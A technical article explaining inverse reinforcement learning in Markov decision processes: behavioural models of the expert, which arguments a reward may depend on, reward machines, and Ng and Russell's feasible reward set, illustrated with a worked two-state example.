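# The form of rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes

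## What inverse reinforcement learning takes in and gives back

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in or to each step it can take. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a mapping from rewards to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse mapping.

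IRL returns a reward function, which assigns a single number to each state, to each state and action, or to each combination of state, action and next state, depending on how the researcher sets up the problem. The policy, which specifies how to act, is a separate object that reinforcement learning computes from the reward in a second step. Some methods called IRL aim only at the policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Most behaviour fits many reward functions. If the expert acts optimally, one of them is always the function that assigns zero everywhere, because every behaviour is optimal under it.

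### The Markov decision process

Most IRL researchers model the expert and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the dynamics, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much.

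A run through the MDP produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a, whether or not π favours it, and follows π from then on. One step of looking ahead connects the two functions (the first sum runs over next states, the second over actions):

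Q^π(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV^π(s')]

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

These are the Bellman equations. The difference Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of action a, which measures how much better or worse the agent does by taking a in state s and then following π than by following π from the start.

For the best achievable values, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

Q∗(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γ max Q∗(s',a')]

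Here the maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state, and the optimal value V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s,a) in state s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey comparing IRL with its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why such an equation has exactly one solution. Putting a guess into the right-hand side gives a new guess whose error is at most γ times the old one, so repeating this converges to the same answer from any starting point.

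An action is optimal in state s if no other action in s has a higher Q∗. A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can earn the highest possible expected return without being optimal, because it takes suboptimal actions in states it never visits.

### An example with two states

An MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions is small enough to try all of this by hand. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is. "Move" switches the state with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in B, including a step that began there, and 0 for every step that ends in A. The discount factor is 0.5.

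The obvious policy is to move in A and stay in B. Staying in B gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in B, so V(B) = 1 + 0.5 × V(B), which gives V(B) = 2. Moving in A succeeds with probability 0.8, and success is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With probability 0.2 the move fails, and the agent gets no reward and tries again one step later. So V(A) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 × V(A) = 1.6 + 0.1 × V(A), and V(A) = 16/9, or about 1.78.

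The policy is optimal if neither of the two actions it avoids has a higher value than the action it chooses in the same state. Staying in A for one step gives no reward and delays all later rewards, so its value is 0.5 × 16/9 = 8/9, which is less than the 16/9 from moving. Moving in B usually takes the agent away from the reward, and its value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 16/9 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 10/9, which is less than the 2 from staying.

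| State | Action | Chance of ending in B | Expected reward of the step | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| A | move | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 |
| B | stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | move | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |

In both states A and B, the optimal action's Q-value is 8/9 higher than the other action's, so the optimal action has advantage 0 and the other has advantage −8/9.

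### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

An observer sees where this expert is and which action it takes, but not the last two columns of the table. IRL is used to infer the rewards behind those columns. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem in general terms. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses and a model of the physical environment, and wants the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an MDP and asked for a reward function given observed, optimal behaviour.

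The expert's behaviour can be given as a policy or as a set of trajectories. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assume the observer knows the entire policy, and the third handles what they call the more realistic case, where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward that best explains either a policy or demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual data set as a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. The observer has to know which states and actions exist, and some versions of the problem also assume knowledge of the dynamics and the discount factor.

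A set of trajectories can contain much less information than the policy that produced it. An optimal expert who starts in B stays there, so a recording of any length gives no evidence of what the expert would do in A. Most theoretical results about IRL concern an observer who knows the whole policy. This is the best case, because any ambiguity that remains for that observer also remains for observers with less data.

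Rawat and Rust recount two reasons Ng and Russell had for recovering the reward instead of just copying the policy. The first was scientific, since reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and such a model needs to include what they are trying to achieve. The second was to build an agent that behaves well in a domain where nobody can write down a good reward by hand. A copied policy would also serve this second purpose, but Ng and Russell argued that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". In the example, "1 for arriving in B" is shorter than a list of what to do in each state, and the difference grows quickly with the number of states.

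Russell also argued, as Arora and Doshi report, that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. Even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a policy useless, while the goal behind it stays the same. Suppose the actions in the two-state example are swapped, so that "stay" now switches the state and "move" keeps it. An agent that copied the expert would keep choosing "move" in A and remain there. An agent that knew the reward would quickly work out the new best policy. However, this argument concerns the expert's true reward, and the observer has only an inferred one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations from a single MDP leave part of the reward undetermined.

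Economists also estimate preferences to predict how people would behave under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has hardly varied it, so researchers could not tell from past purchases alone how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the purchases, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. In engineering, the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes 16 to 24 per cent better by their measure of quality.

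The Danish economists and the route planners need different things from the reward. Skalse and Abate observe that if the purpose is imitation, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred reward matches what the expert wanted, as long as it helps the learner behave well. The match is essential, however, when the purpose is to find out what a person wants. Ramachandran and Amir made much the same distinction in 2007, between learning a reward for its own sake and learning a policy from an expert.

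The purpose also determines how to score an answer. Arora and Doshi reject comparing reward values directly, since rescaling a reward or adding a constant changes the values without changing the optimal policy. Counting the states where the learner's policy matches the expert's has a different weakness, because it gives harmless and ruinous mistakes the same weight. In the example, a learner that stays in both states matches the expert in one of the two, but starting from A it collects no reward, while the expert expects 1.78. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the two policies under the true reward, and they call the difference the inverse learning error. Researchers can compute this error only when they already know the true reward, so they can use it to test methods but not to check an answer about a real person.

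### Three models of the expert

IRL requires an assumption about how the expert's reward leads to the expert's policy, called the behavioural model. For example, moving in A and staying in B is good evidence that the expert likes B, unless the expert seeks out what it dislikes. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

The simplest is that the expert is **optimal**. Its policy satisfies

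π(a|s) > 0 only if Q∗(s,a) = max Q∗(s,a')

with the maximum over all actions a' in state s. Ng and Russell worked with this model. It is unforgiving: if the expert in the example presses "stay" in A even once, the true reward gives that observation probability zero, and an observer who takes the model literally has to discard the correct answer. People do slip, of course, and they act on limited information.

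The **Boltzmann-rational** model, which Ramachandran and Amir used for IRL, leaves room for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ∗(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ∗(s,a'))

The sum runs over all actions a' in s. This formula, the softmax function, turns any list of values into probabilities that favour the larger ones. β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one. With two actions, only the difference between their values matters. In the example this difference is 8/9 in both states, so the expert chooses correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × 8/9)), which is 71 per cent for β = 1 and 99 per cent for β = 5.

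A **soft-optimal** expert also acts at random, but the randomness is part of what it maximises. It receives a bonus for the entropy of its own policy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Its objective is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

where H is the entropy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), and α > 0 is the weight of the bonus. The literature also calls the resulting policy the maximum causal entropy policy. Its values obey a softened version of the Bellman equation:

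Qsoft(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γVsoft(s')]

Vsoft(s) = α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Qsoft(s,a')/α)

Kang derives these equations for α = 1, and the same derivation works for general α. In a single state, the expert picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Qsoft(s,a) + αH(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, gives log q(a) = Qsoft(s,a)/α plus a constant, which is the softmax. Substituting this back gives the logarithm in the second equation. It is a smooth approximation to the maximum of Qsoft(s,a) over actions, and exceeds that maximum by at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions.

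Both noisy policies are softmaxes, with 1/α in the soft-optimal policy taking the place of β in the Boltzmann-rational one, but they differ in how the expert plans. A Boltzmann-rational expert values each action as if it would behave perfectly afterwards, but sometimes slips. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as optimisation error. A soft-optimal expert takes its future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. A traveller who knows that he sometimes misses connections may sensibly take the direct train, even though a flawless traveller would not.

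In the two-state example, the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts happen to behave identically. With α = 1, the soft values are 2.47 for A and 2.69 for B, each about 0.69 above the ordinary value. Since both states gain the same amount, the better action still leads by 8/9, and the soft-optimal expert also chooses it 71 per cent of the time. If A has a second button that does exactly what "stay" does, a Boltzmann-rational expert in B still stays with probability 71 per cent, but a soft-optimal expert stays with probability 68 per cent. The extra button lets the soft-optimal expert act more unpredictably in A, which makes A a slightly better place to end up.

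The entropy bonus can also model an expert who has no preference for randomness. Economists derive the same equations by assuming that the expert is fully optimal but that, at every step, the payoff for each action includes a random term that only the expert sees. Kang proves that if these terms are independent and Gumbel-distributed with mean zero and unit scale, this expert has the same policy as the soft-optimal expert with α = 1. An observer cannot distinguish the two from any record of states and actions, and so can use the softmax formula without deciding whether the expert randomizes by choice or responds to the hidden terms.

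All three models also assume that the expert acts to collect the reward and not to inform the observer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* counts this as a shortcoming of plain IRL. A person who wants a robot to bring coffee every morning at eight can say so in one sentence, but to demonstrate it they would have to make the coffee themselves several days in a row.

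## Which arguments the reward depends on

The expert in the two-state example receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B. Before recovering this reward, an observer has to decide what it may depend on. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell) uses the state alone, written R(s), as Skalse and Abate point out. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the state and the action, R(s,a). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds the next state, R(s,a,s'), and treats R(s) and R(s,a) as special cases in which the missing arguments do not affect the reward.

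### What each domain can express

A reward R(s) depends only on the current state, which is enough for many goals about reaching destinations or avoiding hazards. It is also enough for the two-state expert, although the reward of 1 for arriving in B depends on the next state. An R(s) that gives 2 for every step that begins in B leads to the same behaviour. Each arrival in B is followed by one such step, and the discount factor of 0.5 reduces its reward from 2 to 1. The two returns differ only when the agent starts in B, and then by 2 regardless of its actions.

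A reward of the form R(s) cannot penalize an action itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's lecture slides on Ng and Russell's paper, shows why. The Q-value of an action is R(s) plus the discounted value of the states it leads to. Since R(s) is the same for every action in s, the agent chooses between actions only by the value of those later states.

An agent that dislikes moving between two states, A and B, always stays where it is. Under a state-only reward, staying in A is better than moving only if A has a higher value than B, and staying in B is better only if B has a higher value than A. If the two values are equal, moving is just as good as staying. No R(s) therefore makes this agent's policy the only optimal one, but an R(s,a) of −1 for "move" and 0 for "stay" does.

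The restriction also affects noisy experts. Under any R(s), the gap in value between the better and the worse button is 0.4 times the difference in value between A and B, in both states. A Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal expert must therefore choose the better button equally often in A and in B. If an observer sees the expert choose it 71 per cent of the time in A and 90 per cent in B, no state-only reward can explain those choices under either model.

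A reward of the form R(s,a,s') can also depend on how an action turns out. A gambler who places the same bet at the same table may win or lose, and only the next state differs between the two cases.

| Reward domain | Numbers to recover, for n states and k actions | In the two-state example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | n | 2 | value of being in a state |
| R(s,a) | nk | 4 | cost or benefit of the action itself |
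| R(s,a,s') | n²k | 8 | dependence on the outcome of the action |

Two of the eight numbers in the last row are for transitions that never happen, because "stay" never switches the state. Behaviour in this environment therefore gives no evidence about those two numbers.

### Averaging over the next state

An agent chooses its action before it knows the next state. If it maximises expected return, only the average reward of the step affects its choice:

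R(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')] = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

The capital S' stands for the random next state. The replacement leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The term for time t in that return is γᵗ E[R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)]. Given sₜ and aₜ, the next state has probabilities P(s'|sₜ,aₜ), whatever happened earlier, so averaging over it first turns the term into γᵗ E[R(sₜ,aₜ)]. Optimal and soft Q-functions also stay the same, because R(s,a,s') enters their Bellman equations only inside the sum over next states, so optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts would all behave as before. This is why Cao and colleagues say that, for a fixed MDP, the third argument adds no generality.

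For the two-state example, this gives the expected rewards in the earlier table:

R(A, stay) = 1 × 0 = 0

R(A, move) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

R(B, stay) = 1 × 1 = 1

R(B, move) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Averaging the reward does change the returns of individual trajectories. A failed move from A earns 0 under the original reward and 0.8 under the averaged one. This difference matters when ranking recorded trajectories by their returns, but not when inferring the reward from the expert's policy.

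The formula includes the probabilities P(s'|s,a), so the four numbers are right only for the dynamics that produced them. If the buttons are swapped, as in the previous section, the arrival reward averages 0 for "move" in A and 1 for "move" in B. An agent that kept the old numbers would still count 0.8 for every press of "move" in A. It would value pressing "move" forever at 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6 and pressing "stay" at only 0.89, so it would remain in A and never reach B, just like an agent that copied the expert's policy. Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies fails here, even though the four numbers came from the true reward.

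Many functions R(s,a,s') have the same averages, so recovering one of them does not solve the problem. For the action "move" in state A, let x be the reward for reaching B and y the reward for failing to. Behaviour under the original dynamics depends only on 0.8x + 0.2y, which has to equal 0.8. The true reward has x = 1 and y = 0, but x = −5 and y = 24 fit equally well. If a mechanic repairs the button so that it always works, the expected reward becomes x, which could be 1, −5 or anything else.

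Skalse and colleagues call such a change S'-redistribution. They prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, we can find a reward that has the right averages under the old dynamics and any averages we choose under the new. This is possible because two different probability distributions give two independent equations for the rewards of the possible next states, and these always have a solution. An observer can avoid this ambiguity by assuming, without evidence, that the reward has the form R(s,a).

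### Moving the missing arguments into the state

Someone who wants to use R(s) for a goal that depends on actions or outcomes can add auxiliary states. Skalse and colleagues cite Russell and Norvig's textbook for this. One way is to split every step in two. An agent that presses "move" in A and succeeds first enters a state that stands for the whole transition "A, move, B". It collects the reward there, and every action then leads to B. Each half-step has a discount factor of √0.5, or about 0.71, so two of them multiply to 0.5. Since the reward now comes half a step late, the designer raises it from 1 to about 1.41. The example has two states and six possible transitions, so the new MDP has eight states. Its reward depends only on the state, and its returns are the same as before.

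The choice of domain therefore matters little to the designer of a task, but Skalse and colleagues warn that it may matter to an observer, who may have no data on the auxiliary states. Suppose a video of the agent that dislikes pressing "move" shows its position but not the buttons it presses. The designer's version of this MDP would need separate states for "in B after pressing move" and "in B after pressing stay", but on film a failed move in B looks exactly like staying. An observer who fits R(s) to the two visible states assumes that the agent does not care which button it presses, and cannot use the recording to correct that assumption.

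### In what sense the output is a scalar

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes the reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a "received scalar signal". The agent receives one scalar, or single number, at each step, while IRL recovers the whole function that assigns these numbers. Each trajectory then has one return, and each policy has one expected return from a given starting state.

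The reward is a single number per step, so everything the expert cares about has to be measured in the same unit. Abel and colleagues cite a complaint by Littman and co-authors that it is hard to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A household robot's reward still has to include such penalties, because the robot will sometimes have to risk one of these accidents to avoid the other.

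A reward that depends on none of its possible arguments is a constant. Like the zero reward, it makes every policy optimal, and Cao and colleagues give it as a pathological solution to IRL for an optimal expert. With a noisy expert, the observed behaviour can rule it out. Under a constant reward, a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal expert in the example would press each button half the time, so an observer who sees one button pressed 71 per cent of the time can reject that reward.

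### Weights, networks, deadlines and chance

A table of rewards becomes impractical when there are millions of states. Ng and Russell already used linear functions as well as tables. In a linear reward, the researcher supplies k features, which are functions that measure something about the situation, and the algorithm returns a weight for each:

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

Abbeel and Ng used features of the state alone. *Goal completion*, a forum post that builds on their algorithm, extends the features to states and actions. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the reward stays between −1 and 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the features may be reward terms designed by hand or representations from a pretrained model. With a linear reward, a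 trajectory's return is the sum of its discounted feature totals, weighted as in the reward, so some algorithms only need to match those totals.

Weights are easy to interpret if the features are meaningful, but the features limit which rewards the weights can express. In the two-state example, suppose the only feature is 1 when the agent presses "move" and 0 otherwise. A positive weight makes the agent move in both states, and a negative weight makes it stay in both. The expert's policy is optimal only if the weight is zero, which makes every other policy optimal too. If the feature is instead the chance of ending in B, a weight of 1 gives the four averages above.

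Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features helps with fitting but does not change the problem much. Skalse and colleagues expect a linear reward to reduce the ambiguity, as a smaller domain does. These views are compatible because a rich set of features can still describe the state fully, while requiring the reward to be linear in a few features excludes most rewards.

Even then, the data may not fix the weights. For example, a feature for being in A and a feature for being in B always add up to 1, so increasing both weights by the same amount adds a constant to the reward and changes no policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for this by measuring the error in the weights using the curvature of the loss that the algorithm minimises, so an error counts for little if it hardly affects how well the reward explains the expert.

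A neural network can replace the linear formula. It takes a description of the state, and perhaps of the action and next state, and still outputs one number. A network can represent far more reward functions than a short list of weights can, but its individual parameters can't be read as preferences. Networks with different parameters can compute the same function, so researchers have to compare networks by the rewards they assign.

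Some tasks end after a fixed number of steps, and the goal may have a deadline. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a separate reward function rₜ(s,a) for each time t up to a horizon T, and define the return as the undiscounted sum of these rewards. With three steps, the two-state example would need 12 numbers instead of 4, but the function could then reward being in B only at the third step. Adding the time step to the state would have the same effect.

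An expert's policy can change over time even if the reward does not. An expert who accepts a lower reward now to get higher rewards later will stop doing so near the end, when no time is left to collect them. A reward rₜ that differs at each step could produce the same change in behaviour, so an observer who allows such rewards has more explanations to choose from. Cao and colleagues therefore study the conditions under which an observer can recover a reward that stays the same throughout a finite horizon.

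Rewards can also be random. Suppose each arrival in B gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of always 1. Every expected return stays the same, and so does the policy of every expert that maximises expected return. Skalse and colleagues explain that such behaviour reveals at most the mean of the reward distribution, unless the distribution belongs to a family in which the mean determines everything else. For example, if a reward is always either 0 or 1, a mean of 0.8 implies that it is 1 with probability 0.8.

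This applies to randomness that the expert cannot see in advance. In the economists' model from the previous section, the expert sees the random part of each payoff before acting, so the randomness influences its choices. A risk-averse expert would also distinguish a certain reward of 1 from a gamble between 0 and 2, but none of the three standard behavioural models includes one.

### Goals that no reward on single transitions captures

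All the rewards so far depend on a single step and, in some cases, on the time. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no such reward. One of their tasks is to walk across a grid by always moving in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), and every other policy should be worse.

The two-state example shows why this kind of task fails. Suppose the task is to use a different button in each state. One acceptable policy moves in A and stays in B, and the other stays in A and moves in B. The task concerns the combination of choices, but optimality is decided separately in each state. If both policies are optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each state, so an agent that moves in both states is also optimal, although it breaks the rule.

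Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, that each acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies are not equally good. For example, suppose there are two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. If all three acceptable policies have to be optimal, the fourth is optimal too. If they only have to be better than the fourth, a lower reward for the second action in each state is enough. For the task of always moving in the same direction, even the looser requirement cannot be met.

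To estimate how often no suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each set, they ran a linear program that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares do not measure how often real goals fall outside the formalism, because random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want.

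*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for expressing three classes of task with a Markovian reward, which is one that depends only on the current step. The classes are tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

Despite these results, IRL can still find a reward that fits an expert's behavior, but that reward may miss the expert's goal. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, its policy is optimal for an R(s,a) that equals 1 for that action and 0 for all others. Suppose instead that an expert starts in A or B with equal probability, picks a button by a coin toss and presses that button for the rest of the run. Over many runs, the observer sees each button pressed half the time in each state. Under either noisy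 model, a constant reward reproduces these frequencies exactly, so the observer concludes that the expert has no preferences.

### Inferring rewards that depend on history

The reward for such an expert has to depend on what happened earlier. An arbitrary function of the history is impractical to recover, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A reward machine limits the memory to a finite set of nodes. It has a rule for switching between nodes when the agent reaches a state with a certain label, and a reward for each combination of node and label. For a robot that has to patrol four rooms in a fixed order, the node records which room comes next.

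Each pair of a state and a node is a state in a larger MDP. In that MDP, the reward again depends on a single transition, and ordinary reinforcement learning works. However, the node is an auxiliary state that does not appear in an observer's data.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer the nodes from the behaviour of a soft-optimal expert. It assumes that the observer knows the label of each state but sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. If the expert chooses its actions with different probabilities in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The algorithm turns each such pair of histories into a constraint, and a Boolean satisfiability solver looks for a machine that satisfies them all. At best, this recovers a machine that produces the same policy as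 the true one. If the machine has only one node, this policy equivalence reduces to the usual equivalence between rewards in IRL.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels, and infer the labels and the switching rule together. They then recover the rewards by IRL on the larger MDP. They also prove that histories longer than |S|u² add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes in each machine. If the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of state, true node and candidate node. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop leaves both machines in the same nodes as before. Any conflict between the machines therefore already appears in a history within this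 bound.

For a patrol task with 16 grid cells and four nodes, this bound is 256 steps. In the experiment, histories of up to 9 steps were enough to recover the machine and the labels, apart from their names. Even these gave 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues then tried asking only about the pairs that split the remaining candidate machines most evenly. This version needed about 292,000 pairs and half the running time, and with the larger of two sample sizes it found the right answer in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials.

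These are small grids with simulated experts, and the observer knows the exact probability of each action after each history. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundational step and leave open how robust it is to limited data. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) covers rewards that are noisy and depend on history, but its learner is a reinforcement learning agent that receives the rewards, so it can learn about the noise, which an observer of behaviour cannot.

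If a policy depends on history, that also does not prove that the reward does. Shehab and colleagues note that an agent may need memory either to track its progress through a task or to remember clues about a state it cannot fully see. For example, a guard who checks a room twice may have orders to do so, or may have heard a noise the first time.

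## Rewards that explain an optimal expert

A reward explains an optimal expert's policy if no action has a higher value than the expert's own. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising all such rewards for a given policy. These rewards form the feasible reward set.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Their condition applies to rewards R(s) and to an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. The symbol a₁ denotes the expert's action in every state, so in the two-state example it means "move" in A and "stay" in B. The matrix P_a1 contains the transition probabilities of an agent that acts like the expert, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. P_a contains the transition probabilities for an alternative action a. The reward R and the expert's value function V are column vectors with one entry for each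 state.

The derivation starts from the Bellman equation for the expert's values:

V = R + γP_a1 V

Moving the second term to the left gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so each entry is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted.

The expert's action has to be at least as good as each alternative:

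R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V

As Oh's slides show, the reward for the current state cancels, leaving P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

This condition only compares the expert's policy with taking one different action and then returning to that policy. That is enough because, if no such deviation helps, V solves the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. A reward therefore satisfies the condition if and only if the expert's policy is optimal under it. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in R, so linear programming can search the set efficiently, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

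In the two-state example, the expert's action is 80 percentage points more likely than the alternative to end in B, whichever state the agent is in. Both rows of P_a1 − P_a are therefore (−0.8, 0.8). The inverse matrix has the rows (10/9, 8/9) and (0, 2). Multiplying the two matrices gives (−8/9, 8/9) in both rows, so both inequalities read

8/9 × (R(B) − R(A)) ≥ 0

and the whole condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). On a chart with R(A) along the bottom and R(B) up the side, the feasible set is the half-plane on and above the diagonal. It contains the reward of 2 for being in B and 0 for being in A, but also −6 for B and −7 for A, and 0 for both.

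For the agent from the previous section that dislikes pressing "move", the two inequalities point in opposite directions, and only constant rewards satisfy both.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the possible cases geometrically. They treat each row of the product matrix as a point, so a nonzero reward is feasible if all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. In the first case, no plane does this and no nonzero reward explains the expert, except for constant rewards, which always satisfy the condition with equality because each row of P_a1 − P_a sums to zero. In the second case, some planes do, but each contains at least one of the points, so the expert is always indifferent between actions in at least one state. In the third case, some reward makes the expert's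 action strictly better than every alternative in every state. The two-state expert belongs to the third case.

These cases matter when the observer has to estimate the dynamics. In the second case, a tiny error can move a point across the plane, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no finite number of samples is enough. In the third case, they show that on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. Here β is the margin by which the inequalities hold for some reward whose absolute values sum to 1. In the example, β can be as large as 8/9.

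### Why the zero reward always fits

Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, which satisfies the condition because both sides of every comparison are zero and the inequality is weak. Many rewards can fit the same policy. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and considered it a key issue for all their algorithms.

Replacing "≥" with ">" would remove the zero reward, but could also remove the true one. Suppose a driver has two equally fast routes home and always takes the first. Under the driver's true reward, the two routes have the same value. An observer who requires strict inequalities would reject that reward and conclude that the driver values the second route less.

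The strict version is correct if the observer knows that the expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. In each state, the actions the expert takes must then have equal value, and any action it never takes must have lower value. In the two-state example, the condition becomes R(B) > R(A), which excludes every constant reward, including zero.

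Assuming a strict preference removes only the edge of the half-plane, so a reward of 0 for A and 0.000001 for B is still allowed. The observer also can't get this assumption from the recording, because a driver with a habit looks the same as a driver with a strict preference. Ng and Russell instead chose a reward that separates the expert's policy from others by as much as possible, a method covered in a later section.

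### Rewards that depend on the action

For rewards of the form R(s,a), there is an explicit formula for the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to a 2021 paper by Metelli and other co-authors, and use a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

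R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − c(s,a)

where V is any function of the state, and c is a penalty that is never negative and is zero for every action the expert takes.

To see why every feasible reward has this form, let V be the expert's value function under that reward. The advantage of action a is R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − V(s). Since the expert is optimal, the advantage is zero for the actions it takes and at most zero for the others. Writing the advantage as −c(s,a) and solving for R(s,a) gives the formula. Conversely, for any V and any allowed penalties, the formula gives a reward under which V satisfies the Bellman equation for the expert's policy and no other action has a positive advantage, so the expert is optimal.

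In the two-state example, the formula gives four rewards:

| State | Action | Form of the reward | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0.9V(A) − 0.4V(B) | 0.8 |
| A | stay | 0.5V(A) − c(A, stay) | 0 |
| B | stay | 0.5V(B) | 1 |
| B | move | 0.9V(B) − 0.4V(A) − c(B, move) | 0.2 |

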